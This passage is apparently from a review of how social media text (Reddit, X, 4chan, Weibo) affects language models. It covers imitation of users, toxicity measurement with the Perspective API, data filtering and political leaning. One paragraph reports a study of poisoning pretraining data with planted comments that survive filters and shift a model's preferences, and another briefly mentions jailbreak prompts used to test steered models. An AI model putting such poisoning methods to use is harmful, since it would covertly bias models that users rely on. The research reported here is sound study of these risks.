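Examples worked better than descriptions. Showing a model ten of a person's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. With the best settings, accuracy for the base models was between 75 and 85 percent. The replies then sounded more human but were less similar in meaning to what the person had written. Hashtags and emojis stopped being useful clues, and average word length became the most important one on all three platforms.

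In the same experiment, fine-tuning on a platform's posts helped several instruction-tuned models but made some base models easier to detect. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit for Qwen3 8B, an assistant model, in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*. They gave it three of a user's past replies on X and asked for a fourth, before and after fine-tuning it on 5,000 such cases. The posts were about politics and dated from the first half of 2023.

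Without fine-tuning, the model sounded more positive than real users and used conjunctions differently. Fine-tuning brought it closer to them on every measure. For example, the similarity between its English replies and human ones in complexity, style and tone rose from 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 would mean identical average profiles. The German figure rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. A modest amount of platform text can thus give an assistant much of the register it lacks, at least in short political replies.

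A classifier can detect differences that people miss. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw two conversations of the same length under a Reddit post, one real and one written by a language model, and had to pick the real one. Llama 3 produced the more realistic conversations, partly because it better matched the informality of Reddit users.

All three experiments asked a model to imitate social media users, and most of the models were small. The experiments show how well a model can produce a platform's register on request, but provide little evidence about the register an assistant uses by default when it answers questions. To find out whether that default register contains traces of Reddit or X, researchers would have to count the same features in the assistant's ordinary answers, its base model's answers and the platform's posts.

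## Toxicity on the platforms and in the models

Researchers have mostly measured toxicity with one program, the Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers apply it to comments on social platforms, to training text they want to filter and to the output of models. An error in Perspective can therefore affect the toxicity estimate for a platform, the text a model learns from and the model's toxicity score.

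### How Perspective scores a comment

Perspective scores a short text from 0 to 1, with no information about who wrote it or what it replies to. Jigsaw trained it on comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labelling instructions required only one of these traits. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective reads only the first 501 characters, so a long comment that starts politely and ends in abuse may get a low score.

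Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, so 0.6 would mean a 60 percent chance that the comment is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that half the comments Jigsaw used for calibration were toxic, while the share on most platforms is far lower.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the score and $\pi$ the true share of toxic comments on a platform. If the score is right for the balanced set, and the platform's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the set, the probability that a comment is toxic is

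$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

On a platform where 5 percent of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.6 would then have a 7 percent chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 a 32 percent chance. This is a serious problem for anyone estimating the absolute rate of toxicity. It affects comparisons between platforms less, as long as the researchers used the same version of Perspective and the same threshold.

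The threshold is the score above which researchers count a comment as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless comments. Studies have used 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Perspective makes more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Later research, reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues, found that the program flags too much African-American English and too many reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves). It misses much of the hostility expressed without obvious insults. It scored one abusive word 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Jigsaw never documented who labelled the comments, so outsiders can measure these errors but can't trace their cause.

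Jigsaw also retrained the program without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored 100,000 sentence openings with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic openings by 49 percent.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score new posts in a way that is strictly comparable with the older studies. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed reference. Detoxify, the open alternative that researchers use most, was trained on Jigsaw's public data and reflects the same concept of toxicity.

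### Rates by platform and topic

The broadest comparison of platforms comes from Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*. They ran Perspective on about 500 million comments from eight platforms and counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6. The table gives the percentage of toxic comments for science and for the topics they collected on more than one platform.

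| Platform | News | Politics | Science | Vaccines | Climate change | Conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6 | – | – | 4 | – | – |
| Reddit | 9 | – | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Telegram | 2 | 4 | – | – | – | 12 |
| Twitter | 7 | – | – | 8 | 7 | – |
| Usenet | 9 | 8 | – | – | – | 5 |
| Voat | 19 | 19 | – | – | – | 10 |
| YouTube | 7 | – | – | 4 | 6 | – |

Usenet is a network of discussion groups older than the web, and its comments here date from 1989 to 2005. Voat was a site much like Reddit with hardly any moderation. On Gab, another platform with little moderation, 13 percent of posts across all topics were toxic.

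Voat and Gab stand out, but toxicity is similar across the large mainstream platforms, ranging from 6 to 9 percent for news on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. It varies much more within Reddit, from 1 percent for science to 9 percent for news. Some of the smaller differences may reflect dialect or the years covered. The Reddit news comments are all from 2018, while the Twitter ones are from 2020 to 2022.

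The toxicity of a corpus therefore depends heavily on which topics a developer collects. If a share $m_j$ of the comments comes from topic $j$, and a fraction $t_j$ of that topic's comments is toxic, the rate for the corpus is

$$t = \sum_j m_j\, t_j .$$

A Reddit corpus of 80 percent news and 20 percent science would be $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 7.4$ percent toxic. With the proportions reversed, it would be 2.6 percent toxic. The first corpus would be slightly more toxic than Twitter's news discussions, and the second would be less toxic than any of the Facebook, Twitter or YouTube samples. Subject matter may not fully explain the difference, because moderators of r/science also delete jokes and personal reactions.

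If toxic comments are shorter than average, their share of the training tokens will be lower than the table suggests.

On almost every platform, longer threads had a higher proportion of toxic comments, but that proportion stayed about level from the beginning of a thread to its end. A developer who prefers long threads because they contain more turn-taking will therefore probably collect more toxic text as well. Avalle and colleagues also found no consistent link between toxicity and people dropping out of a conversation, which fits poorly with a definition of toxicity based on making people leave.

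### Hate speech on X after the sale

Almost all of these Twitter comments predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, tracked English-language hate speech from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for posts containing terms from a list of slurs and similar words, then kept those that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity and no more than 0.3 for sexually explicit content. In a check of 100 of these posts, 91 were clearly harmful. Most of the other nine condemned or reclaimed a slur, or were pornographic.

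The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50 percent higher after the purchase. Overall activity rose by only 8 percent, so the share of posts that were hateful rose by about 39 percent ($1.50/1.08 \approx 1.39$). Likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent, compared with 4 percent for posts in general.

Hickey and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the sale or any particular policy, because it began shortly before the sale, many users were joining or leaving, and the researchers could not see what had changed inside the company. Their hate sample contained about 3,000 posts and their sample of ordinary posts contained millions, so even a 50 percent increase would barely change the toxicity rate of X as a whole. Such an increase would matter more to a developer who selects training posts by engagement.

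### The most active users

The minority of accounts that writes most of Reddit's comments is more toxic than average. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) took a random sample of a million Reddit users and scored the toxicity of all 123 million comments they had written up to 2022. Users who wrote more comments over their time on the site had higher average scores, and this difference was present from their first comment. On Wikipedia's discussion pages, the most active editors were the least toxic.

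The average Reddit comment is therefore more toxic than it would be if every user counted equally. Blumer and Kleinberg used Perspective's separate score for severe toxicity, which is meant for very hateful or aggressive comments, so the result may not hold for mild rudeness. The gap between active and casual users was smaller among people who joined in the same period.

The most active users also had the largest share of comments with more downvotes than upvotes. A vote threshold like Dolma's should therefore remove a larger fraction of their comments than of other users' comments, though they would still supply most of the text.

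### The same games on Weibo and Reddit

Comparing the same community on two platforms gives a better idea of what the platform itself contributes. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares posts on Reddit and Weibo, a large Chinese platform, about otome games, which are romance games made mainly for women. The 620,045 posts collected date from January 2024 to May 2025 and include posts about other games as a control. The table shows the percentage of toxic posts.

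| Community | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Games in general | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Genshin Impact (a role-playing game) | 1.52 | 6.00 |
| Otome games in general | 22.20 | 3.71 |

Which platform is more toxic depends on the topic. Weibo is six times as toxic as Reddit for otome games, Reddit is four times as toxic as Weibo for Genshin Impact, and the two hardly differ for games in general. The platform a text comes from would therefore be a poor predictor of its toxicity, even within gaming.

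Part of the largest gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues found the posts. For otome games in general, they searched Weibo by keyword, which also picks up attacks by outsiders, but took Reddit posts from a dedicated subreddit. A smaller gap remains for three particular otome games, where between 6 and 14 percent of posts on Weibo's fan pages were toxic, compared with about 3 to 5 percent in the Reddit communities for the same games.

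The researchers also used a different detector for each platform, DeepSeek-V3 for Weibo and GPT-4o mini for Reddit, because each worked best there. They had first tried Perspective, but its F1 score was only 0.45 on Weibo and 0.30 on Reddit, even with thresholds chosen to suit the data. F1 combines the share of toxic posts a detector catches with the share of its flagged posts that are toxic. The language models scored 0.82 and 0.78. Perspective may do better on political arguments than on fan slang, but its low scores here are a reason to distrust small differences between communities in any study that relies on it.

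### GPT-2's prompts and GPT-4chan

Gehman and colleagues showed in 2020 that base models produce toxic text even from harmless prompts. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had models continue the first half 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48 percent of the harmless prompts, and GPT-3 did so for 50 percent.

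These figures make toxic continuations seem more common than they are, because a prompt counts as toxic if even one of its 25 continuations is. If every continuation had the same chance $q$ of being toxic, a rate of 50 percent would require a $q$ of only about 2.7 percent, the solution to $1-(1-q)^{25} = 0.5$.

Toxic text in a corpus also comes from sources other than conversation. GPT-1, which was trained on books rather than web pages or social media, had the worst result, at 60 percent.

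The strongest evidence that the training text was responsible came from a second experiment. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents, using either toxic or non-toxic ones. The rate for harmless openings rose from 48 to 77 percent after training on the toxic documents and fell from 48 to 23 percent after training on the non-toxic ones.

In 2022 the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's /pol/, an anonymous politics board known for racist and other hateful content. The dataset contained more than 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*. The Gradient recounts that bots running the model then wrote over 30,000 posts on the board within a few days. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, blocked access to it after more than 1,400 downloads.

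GPT-4chan slightly outscored GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Kilcher told viewers that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). The Gradient points out that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning may have raised GPT-4chan's score simply by making it lose some misconceptions and answer more randomly. The project shows that a model can pick up a forum's hostility, but it did not include a control model trained on another forum.

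### Adding 4chan to clean web text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much better controlled experiment with 4chan text. They suspected that a model needs some toxic text in its training data to learn what toxicity is, and that a model that has learned this clearly is easier to keep from producing toxic text.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, but there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept $i$, with a direction $v_i$ of length 1, as

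$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j| .$$

The overlap ranges from 0, when the concept's direction is separate from all the others, to 1, when it coincides with one of them. In a tiny model with twelve patterns and four dimensions, the overlap for a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it. Toxicity is rare in clean web text, so its direction may overlap with unrelated concepts. Pushing a model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

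To test this on language, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. The training data for every version included the same amount of web text from C4. They added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, from 0 to 25 percent, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

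They then trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a text is toxic. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on the model with 25 percent 4chan than on the clean one (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering depends on those heads.

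Steering here means shifting the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan, with the clean model's result first in each cell. ToxiGen is a set of texts about minority groups, and RTP stands for Gehman and colleagues' sentence openings. Perspective scores toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means worse language modelling.

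| Treatment | ToxiGen toxicity | RTP toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
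| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but with any of the treatments, the model trained on it was less toxic than the clean model. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10 percent 4chan text and rose with more, though it stayed below the clean model's level.

Strong steering reduces toxicity the most, but it also does the most damage to the model. It raises the loss from 2.60 to 3.23, which makes the model nearly twice as uncertain about the next token ($e^{0.63} \approx 1.9$). It is fairer to compare settings with about the same loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). The 4chan model does clearly better on ToxiGen, with a score of 8.2 against 19.8, but has no advantage on RTP, where the scores are 14.3 and 13.3. The results for weak steering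 and preference training are more convincing, because toxicity fell on both tests with almost no extra damage to the model.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on the 4chan model and 46 percent on the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 prompts.

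The experiment is good evidence that toxic training text can make a small model easier to detoxify, but much weaker evidence about the best amount to use. The models are tiny by current standards, each setting had only two runs, and the scores came from Perspective, the same program that has trouble with dialect and implicit hostility. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on C4 plus polite forum text, so some of the benefit might come from informal conversation of any kind, which C4 has less of than 4chan does.

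4chan is also far more toxic than the platforms developers normally use. Reddit supplies 2.9 percent of Dolma's tokens. If 7 percent of that text were toxic, roughly the rate for several Reddit topics in Avalle and colleagues' data, toxic Reddit comments would make up about 0.2 percent of the corpus ($0.029 \times 0.07 \approx 0.002$) before Dolma's filters removed any. The experiment started at 5 percent 4chan, so it did not test amounts that small.

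### What filtering costs

The simplest argument for filtering is that it changes the base model itself. Anyone who downloads a base model gets it without steering or preference training, and the developer cannot make them add either. Gehman and colleagues more than halved GPT-2's rate of toxic continuations by training it further on non-toxic text. Further training on tweets made finished assistants more willing to comply with harmful requests, so bad text can also do damage late in training.

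Filtering out toxic text can also make a model perform worse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They made several versions of C4, each without the documents that scored above a given Perspective threshold, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on them. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on questions from many fields. The table shows the average change compared with a model trained on the unfiltered text.

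| Filter | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Remove scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Remove scores below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +1.7% |

Heavier filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which matters if a developer wants to use the model for moderation. The loss in question answering is modest and may come partly from having less text. The last row suggests that the amount of text is not the only factor, because removing the least toxic 8 percent of documents improved the results. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so differences of about a point are uncertain.

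The same researchers removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing its social text, which makes up 1.2 percent of the total, raised the overall score for toxic generation by only 0.4 percent. Removing books lowered the score by 6.2 percent, and removing web pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered it by 5.2 percent. The Pile's social text does not include Reddit comments or tweets, so this result does not rule out those platforms as sources of toxicity. The result for books is consistent with GPT-1's poor performance after training on books. These findings mean that a developer who removes social media text should not expect a model free of toxic output.

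A filter also repeats its classifier's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues warn that filtering with Perspective removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English and of writing by and about gay and transgender people. A model trained on what is left will perform worse on text from these writers. A developer who then checks the model with Perspective will not see the loss in the score, because Perspective rates the missing text as toxic.

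Newer work has looked for alternatives to deleting harmful text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful material that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, starting at the beginning or after 20 or 60 percent of training. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request. The safest base models were those given the rewritten material after an initial period of safe text.

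This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that a model can see too little harmful text in training, but it does not support training on raw abuse. Sam and colleagues compared safe text with rewritten text and refusals, and did not test a model trained on the harmful originals. They also measured compliance with dangerous requests, which differs from rudeness because a model can politely explain how to commit a crime.

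Rewriting toxic training text can also reduce a model's toxicity. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), models trained on the rewritten text used toxic words much less often, though their answers to toxic prompts became somewhat shorter.

Another approach keeps the toxic text and changes the instruction that comes with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers trained Qwen2 7B, a base model, on replies that were both toxic and persuasive. In some versions, the training prompt explicitly asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response". When the request was later left out, models trained with it were less toxic than those trained without it, probably because they had learned to produce abuse on request. They were also slightly more persuasive. Strong wording worked better than mild wording,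 and asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" did not help. Developers who want a model to learn Reddit's arguments without its insults may therefore be able to leave the insults in the training text, although nobody has shown that this works for pretraining on a whole platform's comments.

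## Political leaning

A comment can take sides in politics without insulting anyone, so text that passes a toxicity filter can still lean left or right. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) removed posts that a classifier had labeled hateful, trained models on the rest and measured how the models' political leaning changed. Much of the later research on political training data builds on this experiment.

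### Training on partisan subreddits

Feng and colleagues assembled six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centre and right-leaning versions from both Reddit and news outlets. They took the partisan Reddit text from subreddits on published lists of left- and right-leaning communities, and the centre text from subreddits that are not about politics. Each Reddit corpus had 0.8 to 1 million posts, or very roughly 33 to 47 million tokens.

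The researchers then continued pretraining two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each corpus. RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Before and after this training, they gave both models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The test gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). For RoBERTa, the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" in the gap in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 generated written answers, and a classifier judged whether they agreed with the statement. Such questionnaires have known weaknesses as tests of a model, but the researchers used the same one throughout.

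Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same political direction. In the largest reported shift, left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that people on social media argue more about social issues, while news outlets cover more economics.

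These averages are hard to interpret. The left-leaning Reddit corpus alone moved the social score by 6 points, so the average size of the shift across the three Reddit corpora should be at least 2. The published figure of 1.60 is lower, perhaps because shifts to the left and right partly cancelled out. In that case, it measures the net shift and doesn't establish that Reddit text affects a model more strongly than news does.

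Training on posts and articles from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 mostly moved the models further from the political centre than training on earlier text did. Even with longer training or more partisan text, RoBERTa's economic score stayed near the centre and its social score stayed well short of either end of the scale.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can pick up a political leaning from civil posts, because every version of a model started from the same point and trained with the same settings. It is much weaker evidence about Reddit as a whole. The researchers chose the subreddits for their politics, whereas a developer who copies the entire site gets left-wing and right-wing boards along with a great many about other topics, such as games or bicycles. None of the six corpora had that mixture or contained posts from Twitter.

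### Effects on moderation tools

A model's political leaning can matter even if it never expresses an opinion. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and its four partisan versions to detect hate speech and false claims. The table gives the partisan versions' scores for detecting hate speech against six groups.

| Target of the hate speech | Left Reddit | Right Reddit | Left news | Right news |
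|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Women | 87.4 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues conclude that the right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Among the Reddit versions, the right-leaning one did better for white people but worse for men. Most of the gaps are only one or two points, so some may be due to chance.

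The left- and right-leaning versions each detected more misinformation from outlets on the opposite side and missed more from outlets on their own side. Overall accuracy fell from 88.8 percent for the original RoBERTa to 87.8 percent after training on left-leaning Reddit and 86.0 percent after training on right-leaning Reddit. Combining the partisan versions' judgments raised accuracy to 90.9 percent, so their mistakes partly offset each other.

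### Republican and Democratic Twitter

A year earlier, in *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) had trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats, all from January 2019 to April 2020. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. They counted about 2.5 Democrats for every Republican, but they had chosen their classification thresholds with a similar ratio from a Pew survey in mind, so this is not independent evidence about who used Twitter.

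Each copy then completed each of a set of phrases, such as "Joe Biden is the", 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the sentiment of the completions. The researchers used the scores to predict whether Republicans or Democrats rated each of 30 public figures and groups more highly in an April 2020 national survey. The best version was right for about 29 of the 30 (97 percent). Asked to continue "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic copy gave "hero" a probability of 10 percent, while the Republican copy's most likely word was "liar", at 3 percent.

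Language modelling added little to what the tweets already showed. Searching for tweets that contained each person's surname or each group's name, then scoring their sentiment the same way, got 28 of the 30 right. About two thirds of the completions also appeared in the training tweets, so the copies were often repeating text they had been trained on.

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues report the result most relevant to a whole platform. They trained a single model on both parties' tweets and began its prompts with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". It was right at most 55 percent of the time, compared with up to 77 percent for GPT-2 without Twitter training. Answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70 percent. The researchers suspect that the opposing opinions neutralised each other. Or perhaps few people on Twitter introduce themselves this way, so the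 phrase gave the model little evidence of which side was writing. In either case, a mixture of both sides' posts may affect a model's politics far less than one side's posts would.

### Left and right in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined text that developers have actually used. They took random samples from four pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. These are the results from the 2026 revision:

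| Text | Model and stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
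| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine in ten documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be even higher, because in a test on news articles the labelling method identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. The labels also follow American party lines, so an article supporting public health care would probably count as left-leaning even if it came from a country where all the main parties support public health care.

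Ceron and colleagues break down their results by source only for 94 popular American news outlets, not for social platforms. Partisan documents from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09 percent of the Dolma 3 sample, compared with 0.20 percent from right-leaning outlets. Together they make up about a fifth of the partisan documents in Dolma 3, so news outlets are one likely source of the imbalance.

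A pretraining corpus can evidently lean left without Reddit comments. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four corpora, and it contains no Reddit comments, although it does include web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Falcon 2 was trained on Reddit data as a separate source, but the researchers sampled only RefinedWeb, a collection of crawled web pages, where left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones. Some of those pages may be from forums.

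### What a correlation over eight issues can establish

Ceron and colleagues also compared each corpus with the model trained on it, using eight policy issues. If $a$ documents support a policy and $b$ oppose it, the stance of the corpus is

$$S = \frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.54. On law and order, 1,140 were in favour and 1,568 against, which gives −0.16. The researchers measured the models' stances on the same scale, using 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and collecting 2,160 answers to each.

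The average correlation between data and model was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model with Dolma 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2 with RefinedWeb. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so that result is compatible with no relationship. Five of the seven comparisons in the average involve versions of OLMo 3, so they are not independent.

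With only eight issues, the intervals are bound to be wide. The mix of policies can also raise the correlation. Supporters of four of them, such as a larger welfare state, are usually on the left, while supporters of the other four, such as tighter limits on migration, are usually on the right. If a corpus has a stance of 0.5 on each left-wing policy and −0.5 on each right-wing policy, and a model has stances of 0.1 and −0.1, the correlation is 1 even though the model barely leans left. Much of the reported correlation may therefore reflect only that both the data and the models lean left.

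The stances in the corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile. Pythia's answers would therefore match RefinedWeb about as well as they match the Pile, although Pythia never trained on RefinedWeb. A base model learns only from its training text, so any real leaning must come from there. The correlation between a model's answers and its training text cannot identify which part of the text is responsible, and Ceron and colleagues say explicitly that it does not establish cause.

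Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, found a similar relationship when they asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, they searched five open corpora for relevant documents and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. The models' answers were strongly correlated with the views in the documents but not with the opinions of Americans surveyed about the same cases.

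That comparison makes it less likely that models simply reflect public opinion, but it only shows a correlation. Only the two OLMo models had trained on exactly the corpus the researchers searched. Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models tested, so its own leaning could have affected both its ratings and its answers. One corpus, Dolma, includes Reddit comments, but the researchers did not analyze them separately from the rest of the corpus.

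### State media and planted comments

A source that supplies very little of a corpus can still supply much of its text on one political topic. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, for passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found matches in 1.64 percent of all documents, but the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other sites. Posts on X and Reddit spread similarly when news sites quote them, and a developer who excludes a platform will not remove those copies.

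Waight and colleagues then ran a training experiment with a better control than most. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese text: articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random documents from CulturaX. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Because the two sets of news covered the same events, the difference in their effects probably comes from how the articles were written.

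The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker in most other languages. This fits the idea that a source matters most in contexts that resemble it. But the model's original pretraining included relatively little Chinese, and the researchers trained it on the articles afterward. The articles might have had less effect if the researchers had mixed them into trillions of other tokens from the start.

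People can also write comments to influence future models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found that planted public comments could survive the usual data filters and change a base model's preferences between companies. They simulated the planting instead of posting on real websites. In the larger of their models, which were still small by current standards, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations removed most of the change. They did not test political preferences, so it is uncertain whether planted political comments would have the same effect or whether fine-tuning would remove as much of it.

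### Leanings that appear after pretraining

The main objection to blaming pretraining data comes from Bladon and Bent (2026), who compared the base and chat versions of seven open models from American, French and Chinese developers in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. Each model read about a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and clear preferences mostly appeared after post-training.

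Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version was almost neutral about China, but its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. The base version was also nearly neutral when the questions were in Chinese, even though much of its training text was Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that a model adopts the politics of its pretraining text, although Waight and colleagues tested how models describe China's political system, which is a different task from judging a conflict.

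In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its developer's country or region. With so few families, this could be chance. The neutral result for Mistral's base model means little, because the model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice test does not reveal.

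Their test was about countries, so the results may not apply to left-right leanings. In Ceron and colleagues' study, the OLMo 3 base model already took the same side as its post-trained versions on the policy issues, though its answers were less consistent. Post-training may therefore strengthen one leaning that a base model already has and create another.

### Does Reddit push models left and X push them right?

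A model trained on conversation from one platform could plausibly pick up its users' political leaning. Democrats outnumber Republicans among Reddit's American users, and by 2024 Republicans were posting somewhat more about politics on X than Democrats were. Feng and colleagues found that training on partisan Reddit posts can shift a model's political leaning, and Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on partisan tweets can reproduce the attitudes in them. Because one platform can supply a large share of the conversation in a training corpus, its users' opinions might affect the model's answers most when someone asks a casual question.

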